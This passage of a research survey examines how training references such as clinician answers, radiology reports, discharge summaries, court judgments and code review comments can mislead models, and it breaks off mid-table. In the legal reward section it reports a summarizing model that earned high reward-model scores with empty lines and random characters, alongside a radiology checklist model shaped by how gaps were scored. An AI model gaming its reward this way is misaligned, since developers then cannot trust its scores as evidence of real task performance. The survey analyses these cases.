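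*Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) tested whether raters simply prefer longer answers, as critics often suspect, using advice to people with diabetes who wear glucose monitors. Among the chatbot's answers, longer ones didn't get significantly higher ratings on any measure. Among the clinicians' answers, an extra 100 words were associated with an empathy rating about a quarter of a point lower. This is somewhat reassuring, but the analysis compared longer and shorter answers from the same source, so it can't rule out a preference for the chatbot's general style.

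Experts who trained in the same tradition as the original writers may overlook the same things. Evidence from outside the X-ray can help. A CT scan, for example, can show a nodule that every reader of the X-ray missed. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, restricted their blinded comparison of five models to emergency patients who had a CT scan on the same day as the X-ray.

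### When physicians take the test themselves

In HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 realistic medical conversations, GPT-4.1 grades each answer against criteria written by physicians, not against an archived text. Its grades agree with physicians' grades about as well as physicians' grades agree with one another. OpenAI also had physicians write answers and graded those the same way.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, answers that physicians wrote without help scored lowest. Physicians could improve the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them, but by April 2025 the newest models' unedited answers outscored the physicians'. If developers had used the physicians' answers as references, they would have trained the models toward answers that scored lower than the models' own.

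That doesn't mean the models were better doctors. OpenAI concedes that physicians don't normally write chat-style answers to medical questions. In a consultation, a doctor can give a short answer and wait for the next question, but when she is graded against a checklist, she loses points for everything she leaves out.

A later version, HealthBench Professional, covers tasks closer to clinicians' own work, such as documentation and medical research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and the same model in OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0. About a third of the examples came from physicians trying to expose the models' weaknesses, which should have made the test harder for models than for people. However, OpenAI both designed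 the test and makes the product that scored highest.

Physicians did much better in the comparison of answers about drug treatment. Each of the three evaluators preferred the physician's answer to the chatbot's in at least 97% of cases, and the expert did so every time. This doesn't contradict HealthBench's results, because the models and questions were different. In both comparisons, the physicians knew they were writing an answer to a question, whereas a doctor who copies yesterday's examination into today's note is only trying to finish the note.

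## Findings left unmentioned and facts taken from outside the input

A chest X-ray report with no mistakes can still teach a model something false. This can happen when the report doesn't mention pleural effusion and the training software treats the omission as "no effusion". It can also happen when the report describes an effusion as smaller than on Tuesday's film but the model never receives that film.

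### When silence counts as absence

A radiologist who writes "no pleural effusion" has recorded that she looked for one and found none. If she writes nothing about effusions, a reader can't tell whether she found none, saw a small one that didn't matter, or never checked.

The harm from entering "absent" when a report doesn't mention a finding depends on why radiologists leave it out. Suppose 1,000 reports don't mention an effusion, and 30 of those patients have one. Entering "absent" is then right 97% of the time. If the 30 are scattered oversights, they will have little effect on the model. But if most are small effusions left out because doctors expect them after heart surgery, the model can learn to call such effusions absent.

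Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) take an alternative approach in *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation*. Their model first predicts whether the report will mention a finding, then whether the finding is positive, negative or uncertain. They do this because "not mentioned" is the most common status in chest X-ray data, so a model that predicts one status per finding tends to choose it and miss rarer abnormalities. On its own, predicting mention first raised the F1 score on the Boston data only from 0.460 to 0.467. The model also still has to learn which findings radiologists choose to mention.

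### An experiment with unmentioned findings

*Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph*, from October 2026, tested how this choice affects reinforcement learning using two models. The first fills in a checklist of 12 findings from a frontal chest X-ray, marking each as present or absent. It is instructed to mark all 12 but can leave some out. The second model, the checker, reads the checklist and one sentence from a radiology report, such as "No pleural effusion", and decides whether the checklist supports the sentence. The first model never receives the sentence and the checker never receives the image, so the checker's only information about the patient comes from the checklist.

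The researchers paired X-rays from CheXpert Plus so that the report-derived labels in each pair match on 11 findings and differ on the one in the sentence being checked. For "No pleural effusion", the effusion label is "absent" for the first patient and "present" for the second, so the checker should accept the sentence for the first and reject it for the second.

The researchers trained only the checklist model, using GRPO, and left the checker unchanged. The model wrote 16 checklists for each X-ray, and each checklist earned a reward of 1 if the checker's verdict agreed with the label and 0 otherwise. Before the checker read a checklist, software put the findings in a fixed order and marked any missing ones as absent. The researchers did this because under an earlier reward, which gave malformed checklists zero, the model had learned to write valid, complete checklists while barely changing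 which findings it marked as present.

The main measure was the Youden index, which is the share of first patients for whom the checker accepts the sentence, plus the share of second patients for whom it rejects the sentence, minus 1. A checker that accepts 60% of the sentences it should accept and rejects 55% of those it should reject scores 15%. A checker that always gives both patients the same answer scores zero. The researchers also tracked false alarms, the share of sentences the checker should accept but rejects (40% in this example).

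After three training runs, three checkers read the same checklists for 273 pairs of X-rays from new patients. The first was the checker used in training. The second was MedGemma, which was not used in training. The third was a simple rule that looks up whether the checklist marks the finding as present and counts a missing finding as absent. The table shows the changes in percentage points, averaged over the three runs.

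| Checker | Youden index before training | Change in Youden index | Change in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 3.3% | +12.6 | −2.7 |
| MedGemma | 2.2% | +11.8 | +3.4 |
| Checker used in training | 4.0% | +6.6 | +6.8 |

The checklists improved, though from a level barely above chance. To test whether the model was using the images, the researchers shuffled checklists among X-rays with the same finding. In all three runs, the real arrangement scored higher than every one of 200 shuffles. But the researchers had also set a limit of 5 points on the rise in false alarms, after allowing for chance, and MedGemma's result didn't meet it.

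Oddly, the checker that supplied the reward showed the smallest gain, partly because of gaps in the checklists. In training, this checker received checklists with every gap filled in as "absent", but in the test it received them as written. The reward hadn't penalized gaps, and the three trained models listed an average of 7.6, 10.7 and 11.9 of the 12 findings, compared with 10.4 before training.

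The researchers then gave the checkers the same checklists in the training format, with the gaps filled in. On 237 pairs they had used during development, the training checker's measured gain rose from 3.8 to 6.0 points, while MedGemma's fell from 7.0 to 3.1. The checklists were the same, so the model's ability to read X-rays hadn't changed. Neither shift is statistically clear on its own, but the difference between them is (6.2 points, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 10.5). On the new patients the difference was 7.7 points. Most of it came from the entered absences, not the fixed order.

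Checkers evidently differ in how they treat findings missing from the checklist. The researchers had eight models judge negative statements that agreed with the label but concerned such a finding. Gemma-3-4B accepted 1.0% of these statements, the training checker 64.0%, MedGemma 79.0% and Phi-4-mini 97.0%. The same checklist could therefore almost always receive the reward with one checker and almost never with another. Model size doesn't explain the pattern, since a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model accepted 91% and a 27-billion-parameter one 56%.

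After every gap was filled in as "absent", seven of the eight checkers accepted at least 97% of these correct statements. But they also accepted about 90% to 98% of negative statements that contradicted the label, because a checker can no longer distinguish a finding the model overlooked from one the model ruled out.

In a follow-up, the researchers penalized gaps by subtracting a quarter of the share of missing findings from the reward, so a checklist missing three of the 12 findings lost about 0.06. The trained models then listed all 12 every time, which they could do without knowing the answers, and the researchers detected no further gain in the Youden index.

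No radiologist checked the study's report-derived labels against the images, so the gains show better agreement with reports, not necessarily better reading of X-rays. The model used as the training checker also did better when it read the sentence first, then looked at the X-ray and reasoned about it, than when it used the trained checklists. Its Youden index was 16.1% with the first method, with 18.6% false alarms, and 10.6% with the checklists, with 55.9% false alarms.

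A similar test with everyday photographs found no detectable difference between checkers. But the checklist models in that test were right about the object in question roughly 95% of the time, so the treatment of gaps could make little difference. The radiology result is still good reason for developers to decide what a gap means before training, and to use the same rule in testing.

### Comparisons with scans the model never saw

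In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) searched MIMIC-CXR for 18 terms that can signal a comparison with an earlier exam, such as "unchanged", "prior" and "stable", and found at least one in 76.3% of reports. This figure somewhat overstates how many reports make comparisons, because the most common term, "change", also occurs in descriptions of disease such as "emphysematous change".

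If a model receives only the current X-ray and the reference reads "heart size is unchanged", the model can't tell from the image whether this is true. Supervised fine-tuning still makes those words more probable, so the model learns to write them when radiologists tend to. A reference-based reward can have a similar effect. Since GREEN penalizes both invented and missing comparisons, the model is less likely to be penalized if it includes a comparison only when most archived reports for that kind of film do.

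An invented "stable" could delay treatment a patient needs. It can also replace useful information. Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) note in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* that "cardiac size is unchanged" doesn't tell the reader whether the heart is enlarged.

An experiment in *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) shows that the reference reports cause much of this. The model mentioned earlier reports it had never received in 43.0% of its own reports. The researchers then deleted sentences with such mentions from the training data and restarted training, which cut the invented mentions by 99.8%. The F1 score for CheXpert labels fell by 4.0%, perhaps because some of the deleted sentences also described the current film.

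Ramesh and colleagues tried to keep that information by removing only the words that made a comparison. This sometimes damaged the text, as in "There is seen moderate congestive heart failure vascular cephalization." They also had GPT-3 rewrite the affected sentences, but this was less accurate and would have cost an estimated $16,560 for the whole archive. A system retrained on the word-edited reports scored slightly higher on a test set from which a radiologist and two medical students had removed the comparisons.

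Banerjee and colleagues had GPT-4 edit about 20,000 training reports to remove references to earlier exams, so that "Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present". Their original model referred to earlier exams in 1.34 lines per report, and after fine-tuning on the edited reports it still did so in 1.28. They conclude that better data alone can't solve the problem.

Their own counts suggest another explanation. GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the references to earlier exams, leaving roughly 1.2 such lines per edited report. The fine-tuned model was therefore inventing comparisons about as often as they appeared in its training data. In the 2023 experiment, where the deletion was more thorough and training started again, the invented comparisons almost disappeared.

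Banerjee and colleagues had more success with DPO, training the model to prefer each edited report to its original. This cut the number of lines to between 0.28 and 0.42, depending on how much weight training gave to the edited lines. But in a blinded review of 33 cases, the version with the fewest invented comparisons made a clinically significant error in 85% of its reports, compared with 64% for the original model.

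Removing comparisons has another drawback. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* that a model trained without them can't describe a real change when it receives an earlier film. Their method adjusts the model's internal activations as it writes, without retraining, to steer it away from language about the past. A hospital could switch this off for patients with earlier films. On the Boston data, the method lowered a classifier's average score for references to the past from 0.237 to 0.189, so much of the problem remained.

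Developers can also give the model the information the radiologist had. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, trained MedGemma-4B with earlier studies, additional views and the reason for the exam, where these were available. When tested without this context, the model used words suggesting a comparison in 10.7% of findings sections, versus 22.9% for a version trained on single images, and in 25.8% of impressions, versus 43.8%. A model that trains on cases with and without earlier studies can learn to make comparisons only when it has an earlier study. The count is approximate because the word list includes terms such as "developing" that don't always imply a comparison.

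The references in that experiment came from Delbrouck and colleagues' standardized reports. GPT-4 was supposed to remove the comparisons from these reports, but one reference impression still begins "Worsened left basilar opacity".

The problem persists in newer models. Fan and colleagues had two physicians assess generated reports for 22 exams from a local hospital. The physicians found unsupported comparisons in 20 of the baseline model's reports and 9 of the new model's.

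### What discharge summaries add

The gap between what the writer knows and what the model receives is often wider in discharge summaries, which describe a patient's hospital stay and what should happen after the patient leaves. The doctor writing one may have talked to the patient and changed a prescription that morning, while the model gets only the earlier notes.

Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, measured this gap for 200 hospital stays. They used a language model to split the physicians' summaries into 33,522 facts and look for each in the patient's earlier notes. The model found support for only 18.8% of them, compared with about 65% of the facts in summaries written by two language models. A model that reproduced every supported fact would still miss more than four-fifths of the facts in the physicians' summaries.

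*Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024) defines a summary as faithful only if it follows logically from the source notes, so even a true statement can be unfaithful if the notes don't support it. Discharge summaries also leave out information. *What's in a Summary?* (Adams, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2021) cites a review in which 33% to 63% of summaries lacked diagnostic test results, and calls such reference summaries "silver-standard".

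Unsupported facts in reference summaries teach a model to invent details. Suppose summaries for pneumonia patients always state how long to continue an antibiotic, but the earlier notes never do. The right length is five days for half of the patients and seven or ten for the others. A model can learn that the summary needs a number of days, but it can't work out from the notes which number is right for a given patient. The doctors know the number, so they never write that the notes omit it, and fine-tuning on their summaries makes a model unlikely to write that either.

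A reward can encourage the same guess. Suppose a matching fact earns one point and a wrong one has no penalty. If "five days" is right half the time, it earns half a point on average, while leaving out the duration earns none. If a wrong duration loses one point, both choices average zero, so the penalty must exceed one point before leaving out the duration scores better. Code review comments that depend on files the model never receives create the same incentive to guess.

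### Revising the summaries before training

Adams, Shing and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, tested whether editing the references would reduce invented content. The reference was the section of each discharge summary that describes the hospital stay, and the input was the patient's earlier notes. By their automatic test, 59% of the reference sentences were not fully supported by those notes.

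One such sentence describes a patient who took Robitussin and codeine for a cough. The cough is in the notes, but neither medicine is. In another, a chest tube came out "without complications", but the notes record only its removal. That doesn't establish that there were no complications, though the doctor who wrote the summary probably knew whether there were any.

The researchers trained a model to rewrite these sentences. To create examples for it, they took sentences that the notes did support, corrupted them with other medical terms, and taught the model to restore the originals. It then changed the sentence about Robitussin to "When she arrived on the floor, she was on BiPAP and had a cough." (BiPAP is a form of breathing support, which the notes did mention.)

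They then trained summary-writing models on different versions of the references. The table gives the share of medical terms in the generated summaries that had no match in the notes, and the share of the references' supported terms that the summaries included.

| References used in training | Unsupported terms in output | Supported reference terms included |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8% | 48.2% |
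| Poorly supported references removed | 18.4% | 46.9% |
| Rewritten, staying close to the notes | 3.8% | 54.0% |
| Rewritten more freely | 5.6% | 57.1% |

Rewriting worked much better than discarding, partly because it kept all the training examples. The comparison is somewhat biased toward rewriting, though, because the researchers used similar automatic measures to revise the references and to score the results. A clinician who rated summaries of ten hospital stays also scored the freely rewritten version higher than the original for consistency with the notes (3.5 vs. 1.5 out of 5), but lower for coherence (2.7 vs. 3.5).

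The patient presumably did take Robitussin, so the revision removed a true statement. The revised reference is a fairer target for a model whose input doesn't mention the medicine, but a less complete account of the patient's stay.

Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, found that a small amount of careful editing can help. Two senior medical students checked 100 patient summaries written by doctors against a short account of each hospital stay. They marked 286 facts that the account didn't support, only 15 of which contradicted it. The researchers stress that most such facts aren't doctors' errors, and that using the short account instead of the full record probably inflated the count.

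They then fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on either the 100 original summaries or the same summaries with the unsupported facts removed or replaced. On 20 new cases, training on the edited summaries reduced the number of unsupported facts from 2.60 to 1.55 per summary, while the number of missing key facts hardly changed. In one example, the model trained on the originals generated an instruction for a patient to increase metformin, a diabetes drug, to 1,000 mg twice a day, although that dose wasn't in the account. The model trained on the edited summaries didn't include a new dose.

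GPT-4 wrote 0.70 unsupported facts per summary after seeing five original examples, 0.40 after five edited ones, and 0.45 with no examples. It may have done slightly worse with the original examples than with none, but 20 cases are too few to be sure.

Standard word-overlap scores can miss such improvements. In the same study, a smaller model trained on tens of thousands of unedited summaries produced summaries closest to the doctors' wording, but the two students rated GPT-4's summaries higher on all five of their criteria.

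Dua and colleagues found that, for summaries by Llama-3.3-70B, ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.49 with agreement on facts the notes didn't support, but only 0.10 with agreement on supported facts. Using ROUGE-L as a reward might therefore mostly encourage the model to match facts it has no way to check. Llama's summaries contained 3,603 unsupported facts, 946 of which matched the physician's summary. Some of these may have been sound inferences and others lucky guesses, but a reward based only on the reference would score them the same.

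## Court decisions as training targets

Suppose a man borrows a stranger's phone and runs off with it. *LegalEvolver* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a case like this to show that Chinese law separates theft from fraud by what the victim intended when handing over the phone. A judge who has settled on theft might write that the victim "lent him the phone for one call", while one who has settled on fraud might write that the man "tricked the victim into giving up the phone". Either sentence could be a fair account of what happened, but each suggests which ruling will follow.

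Judges can, in good faith, describe the facts of a case in a way that supports their ruling, because a judgment has to justify its result. But a model trained to predict rulings from these descriptions can succeed by learning how judges describe losing claims. If a lawyer later gives it a client's own account, that wording will be missing.

### Telltale phrases in employment cases

Watson and colleagues measured how much models gain from such signs in their UK Employment Tribunal data. For each of the 33,158 claims, a model received a short description of the claim, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts, usually under 100 words. It had to predict a win, a loss or some other outcome, such as an order to submit more evidence. A language model had written the summaries from the judgments, with instructions to leave out the outcome.

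The instructions didn't fully work. Two annotators checked the 1,128 claims in the test set, and at least one found language that revealed the outcome in 289 of the claims (25.6%). Nearly all the standard classifiers performed better on these claims than on the rest. The exception was a model based only on single words, which makes sense if phrases like "claimant failed to" are what reveal the outcome.

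The best model used three-word phrases. The researchers had DeepSeek, a language model, review the 5,000 most frequent phrases, and it flagged 200 as plausibly disclosing the result. They then trained and tested the best model with and without those phrases. The table gives the Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes, out of 100.

| Phrases available | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All phrases | 62.27 |
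| All in training, but the 200 removed from the test | 60.85 |
| The 200 removed before training | 61.62 |
| Only the 200 | 56.07 |

Two law PhD students who specialized in employment law scored about 51 with the same summaries and descriptions, lower than a model that used only 200 phrases. Yet a model that never had those phrases lost less than a point. This could be because other phrases contain much of the same information. It is unclear whether those other phrases are fair evidence or giveaways that the audit missed.

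The audit was too unreliable to settle that. A law professor and a PhD candidate each judged 30 of the phrases without knowing DeepSeek's answers, and they agreed with each other on 73%. DeepSeek's answers matched the PhD candidate's on 67% and the professor's on 53%. Random guessing would have matched the professor's about half the time.

Watson and colleagues include "unauthorised deduction from" among their examples of leakage. The phrase is probably the start of "unauthorised deduction from wages", a type of claim that workers can bring. If so, it doesn't indicate how the court ruled, though it could still help predict the outcome if wage claims succeed more often than others. Some of the 56.07 may therefore be legitimate prediction. The model retrained without the 200 phrases may also still have had plenty of real giveaways to learn from, so its score of 61.62 doesn't show that leakage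 hardly matters.

### Predicting the winner from tone

A judge's tone can also reveal the result, even without a telltale phrase. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tested this on decisions from US district courts. They had a language model extract only the events that led to the dispute, then checked how well the framing of those facts predicted the winner. Across three groups of cases, framing alone gave an AUC of 0.551 to 0.627, somewhat better than guessing. Models that read the full account of the facts scored 0.70 to 0.75, even on cases later than those in their training data, so tone explains only a minority of what they learned.

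The effect depended on the stage of the case. The researchers report separate results for two groups:

| Stage | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | 0.718 | 0.656 |
| Summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) | 0.601 | 0.527 |
| Motion to dismiss (before any evidence) | 0.573 | 0.538 |

After a trial, the judge writes findings about what happened, while at the motion-to-dismiss stage the facts come from the plaintiff's complaint. Spangher and colleagues conclude that the framing signal comes mainly from the judge's authorship. The figures fit that explanation, but the three stages involve different cases and legal questions. Judges also write the decisions on summary judgment, where tone predicted much less. Tone may be most predictive when the judge has had to choose between two versions of events.

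Spangher and colleagues also found that leaks can remain after they seem to have been removed. They revised their extraction prompt over six rounds, until a second language model, prompted to name the winner from the facts alone, detected no real leaks in any group. A simple classifier based on word frequencies still detected some. For example, stock language about settlements revealed little about the outcome of any one case but was linked to the outcome across thousands.

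In one group of cases, the extraction step leaked the label into the text. Some of the source documents were short forms sending a case back, by agreement, for reconsideration. They contained no facts, so the language model made them up. The researchers read 20 extracts from this group and found that five were invented, four of which were labeled positive. A classifier could therefore learn to predict a win from the style of the invented accounts. Removing the suspect documents eliminated 2,639 of the 52,841 cases, and 94% of those removed were labeled positive.

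### The same cases before the ruling

The most direct way to measure the effect of hindsight is to find a description of each case written before the decision. The European Court of Human Rights publishes such descriptions for some applications. When it asks a government to respond to a complaint, often years before the judgment, it issues a summary of the facts as the applicant describes them, with questions for the government.

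Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (2021), trained models to predict whether the court would find a human rights violation. They used the same cases twice, once with the facts section of the final judgment and once with the earlier document. The table gives Macro-F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1, for H-BERT, a language model adapted to long documents.

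| Year of the test cases | Facts from the judgment | Earlier document |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 2017 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 2018 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 2019 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 2020 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

In four of the five years, H-BERT did far better with the facts as the court wrote them up afterward in its judgments than with the earlier documents. The judgments were slightly longer, but cutting them to the length of the earlier documents made little difference to a simpler model's performance. The simpler model did about as well as H-BERT on the earlier documents (0.65 in 2019), but H-BERT was well ahead on the judgments (0.92 compared with 0.79). H-BERT was evidently better at using something that only the judgments contained.

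Some of the gap may reflect legitimate information in the judgments. The earlier document gives the applicant's side, while the judgment also draws on the government's response and the court's investigation. The models that used the earlier documents were better at recognizing violations than at recognizing cases without one, as we might expect of models given only the applicant's side. The gap therefore combines the effects of hindsight and a fuller record, which the experiment can't separate.

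Scores on the 2020 judgments fell sharply for all three models tested, for no clear reason. The researchers checked the length of the cases, the vocabulary and the mix of countries, found nothing unusual, and called the year an anomaly.

### Replacing judgments or auditing them

Researchers disagree about how to use judgments as training data. Some argue that a model meant to forecast rulings should get only documents from before the ruling. Medvedeva and colleagues propose calling anything else "classification". *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) cites a review of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions, of which only 12 did so. It compares the others to teaching to the test, because the text of a judgment contains the verdict. This comparison fits the crudest studies, but researchers can exclude the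 verdict by using only the facts section. Medvedeva and colleagues did this, and most of their scores were still much higher with judgments than with documents from before the ruling.

Watson and colleagues defend auditing judgments rather than insisting on the parties' claim forms and responses. Researchers can rarely get those documents, so requiring them would end most of this work in the UK. Early documents can also lack facts that legitimately decided the case. Watson and colleagues would instead treat judgments as "potentially contaminated texts", look for phrases that reveal the outcome, and report whether a model still performs well without those phrases.

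The two sides' main experiments found effects of very different sizes. Removing 200 phrases lowered the tribunal model's score by less than one point out of 100, while switching to earlier documents lowered H-BERT's by 16 to 28 points in every year but 2020. The courts and models differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But the audit removed only phrases that one language model flagged as giveaways, and the European comparison suggests that hindsight may affect much more of the text than those phrases.

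Developers could help check whether an audit worked by training a model on the audited judgments and testing it on a few hundred claim forms. If its score held up, the audit would have been good enough for that court. Without such a test, auditing is better than nothing, but a good score on the remaining text is weak evidence that the model can forecast anything. Kapoor and colleagues would limit the model's use however well it scored. They accept a tool that warns lawyers about common errors in their filings, but not one that makes decisions or gives a judge its final recommendation.

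### Disputes that never reach a ruling

Most disputes end before a judge rules on them, so even a perfectly neutral judgment describes an unusual dispute. In 2020, the European Court of Human Rights dismissed 37,289 applications as inadmissible, while 1,901 led to judgments, about one in 20 of those it disposed of. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, reviewed JURI SAYS, an online system that Medvedeva and others built to forecast this court's decisions. The project warns that the system was trained only on applications that the court had sent to a government for a response, so it may be less accurate on others.

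Settlements can bias an archive further. Suppose 1,000 workers have claims against their employers. Of these, 600 have strong claims with a 90% chance of winning in court, and 400 have weak claims with a 20% chance. If all of them went to court, 620 would win. But employers settle 500 of the strong claims to avoid losing. The court then decides 100 strong claims and 400 weak ones, and 170 of the 500 workers win. The archive shows a success rate of 34% instead of 62%.

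A model trained on this archive could still advise new clients well if the written facts showed which claims were strong, but it goes wrong when they don't. For example, if employers settle because of a damaging email that never appears in a judgment, the model learns from the cases without such an email and is too pessimistic about clients who have one.

Researchers sometimes narrow the selection of cases themselves. Spangher and colleagues dropped settlements and, in their final version, people without a lawyer. In one group of cases, those people had won 3.9% of the time, compared with 14% for others. Dropping them stops a model from using the lack of a lawyer as a shortcut, but the results then provide little information about the people who might most want a free legal forecast.

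Old rulings can also mislead a model because success rates change. Spangher and colleagues found that the plaintiffs' success rate in one area had fallen from 22% to 10% since the 1980s. A model trained on the whole period would overestimate plaintiffs' chances today, even if every ruling was right when the judge made it.

### Contract clauses that lawyers copy

Contracts have a different flaw, which is that a clause can survive for decades without anyone deciding to keep it, because lawyers usually start a new contract from an old one. Mitu Gulati and Robert Scott examine a famous case in their 2013 book *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*. Government bonds have long included a pari passu clause (Latin for "in equal step"), which promises that the bond will rank equally with the country's other debts. In 2000, a court in Brussels accepted an investment fund's argument that the clause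 barred Peru from paying its other bondholders unless it also paid the fund.

Many lawyers who worked on such bonds thought the court had misread the clause, but they kept putting much the same wording into new bonds for years. Gulati and Scott interviewed lawyers in the field and found that many couldn't explain what the clause was for.

A model trained on these bonds would learn the clause very well. If developers also rewarded it for similarity to past contracts, it would score lower for leaving the clause out or rewriting it to prevent another such ruling. The number of copies doesn't show whether lawyers still think the clause is a good idea, since most were made without reconsidering it. As with copied medical notes, checking the references for disagreement won't reveal the problem.

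### Rewards for matching past rulings

The evidence about hindsight comes from Watson, Medvedeva, Spangher and their colleagues, who all trained classifiers to predict outcomes. Their results show that judge-written facts contain clues to the ruling. None of them used reinforcement learning on court decisions, and no one seems to have tested whether a reward makes a model rely on those clues more than ordinary training does. There is some reason to worry that it does, because a model gets the same reward for the right outcome whether it reasoned from the law or recognized the judge's tone.

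*LegalEvolver*, from November 2026, for example, uses such a reward to train a model to read the facts of a Chinese criminal case, search for relevant law, and predict the law articles, the charge and the prison term. Part of the reward depends on whether these three predictions match the court's ruling. Another part scores the model's search queries against a checklist.

The ruling also shapes that checklist. A language model creates it by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same case and identifying what was better about the successful searches. An attempt is fully successful only if the articles, charge and term all match the ruling. If the ruling was wrong, or the judge's wording revealed it, that error or shortcut could therefore affect both parts of the reward.

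Yang and colleagues tested the method on two collections, one of cases with a single defendant and one of cases with several. The table shows accuracy on the first collection and the average of all 12 scores across both, in percent. The last four rows give results for the same small model, Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Charge | Prison term | Average of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier, without search | 76.4 | 19.2 | 56.8 |
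| Search, without further training | 58.2 | 10.2 | 45.2 |
| Fine-tuning on successful attempts | 76.6 | 20.0 | 58.5 |
| GRPO with a reward for the outcome | 78.2 | 21.2 | 59.9 |
| *LegalEvolver* | 79.4 | 22.1 | 61.5 |

Fine-tuning produced most of the improvement. GRPO added 1.4 points to the average, and the checklists added 1.6. BERT (first row), an older kind of language model, looked up no law but came within five points of the full system. Models must therefore be able to match many past rulings using the description of the facts. Some of that is surely legitimate, since a description of a stabbing points to a charge of violence. But these scores can't show how much comes from the way the court wrote up the facts.

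The low scores for prison terms show another problem with using a ruling as the only right answer. The law often allows a range of sentences and the judge picks one, so a model that proposes a different lawful sentence is marked wrong. Random variation in judges' choices is mostly noise, but if courts habitually punish one group more harshly, the model can get a higher reward by doing the same.

Other projects add terms to the reward. *JPO* (2026), which also predicts criminal judgments, combines the quality of the legal prediction with scores for the structure and consistency of the reasoning. Most collections contain only facts and outcomes, so a stronger model writes the reasoning that the smaller model first learns from. *Unilaw-R1* (2025) uses a language model to judge whether an answer is legally valid, but the criteria include agreement with the expected outcome. Reinforcement learning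 doesn't always help. In *ReGal* (2025), Nigam, Tyagi and colleagues used feedback from an AI system to train a model on Indian judgments, and it scored below models trained by supervised methods.

Some developers reward the style of legal writing. Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, argue that a reward for the right outcome can miss bad reasoning and omitted facts. They score substance and reasoning separately, in most cases with a language model that doesn't see a reference answer. But they also reward closeness to the style of real Chinese court documents:

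Style reward = −(d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅) / 5.

Each d measures how far a text is from the average court document in one respect: its legal terms, emotive words, conjunctions, sentence length or stock phrases. The researchers divide each distance by the average distance for a set of good legal texts. A typical text from that set therefore scores about −1, while one that matched the averages exactly would score 0. A model can outscore real legal writers by staying closer to the averages than they do. The formula also leaves out the question, so it doesn't penalize an answer for applying the wrong statute. *LexPro-1.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes a simpler reward of this type, for using the prescribed format of each legal document.

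Summaries of judgments can serve as references too. *CoPERLex* (2025) trains a model to pick out the most important sentences in a case. The reward is the average of three ROUGE scores against a stored summary, so selecting a point of law that the summary leaves out adds little to the reward.

A learned reward can avoid this dependence on one summary, but it brings back reward hacking. *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) describes a reward model trained on pairs of better and worse summaries of court rulings. The summarizing model soon learned to get high rewards by producing empty lines and random characters. Rescaling the rewards made training more stable, but progress was slow.

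*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes to base the reward on formal verification instead of past rulings. A model translates legal rules into a formal language, and a program checks the result, much as proof checkers do in mathematics. The reward would then not depend on judges' tone or sentencing habits. The method would work best where the law is precise, as with a filing deadline or a tax threshold. In the case of the borrowed phone, someone would still have to decide what the victim intended before the program could check the result.

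## Human code review as a training target

Developers can run a program to see whether it works, a check that medicine and law mostly lack. But much of the training data for code review models consists of comments programmers wrote to one another, and running the code doesn't show whether a comment was worth making.

### What reviewers write

Reviewers see a proposed change as a "diff", in which added lines start with a plus sign and removed lines with a minus sign. They attach comments to particular lines, and the author replies or revises the code until they approve it. Suppose a programmer adds these lines to a function that looks up a customer's orders:

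```
+ if (orders.isEmpty()) {
+     return null;
+ }
```

For a customer without orders, the function now returns null, which means no value at all, and any code that tries to count the orders will probably crash. A reviewer might leave one of these comments, all of which come from real reviews of other changes:

- "I think we should return an empty list instead of null here."
- "Why do we need this?"
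- "Awesome work so far, Eli!"

Only the first suits a model meant to find problems, because it identifies a flaw and a remedy, and anyone can check it against the code.

*DeepCRCEval* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists the question among comments unsuitable for models, which usually write one comment and never see a reply. The question also fits almost any change, so a model can learn to ask it without understanding the code. The third comment, which *Code Review Automation* (Tufano, Dabić and colleagues, 2024) reports from a test set, contains no information about the code.

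Models pick up these habits. Lu and colleagues gave five earlier review models a program in which two processes could wait forever for each other. One model's entire review was "Why is this needed".

### How much of the archive is unsuitable

In their July 2026 study, Centellas-Claros and colleagues drew 383 random pairs of diffs and review comments from the CodeReviewer training data. Two researchers independently judged whether each comment was useful feedback that a model could be expected to write from the diff alone. Their agreement was 0.758 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After discussing their disagreements, they classed 184 pairs (48%) as unsuitable.

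| Problem | Pairs | What the comments were like |
|---|---|---|
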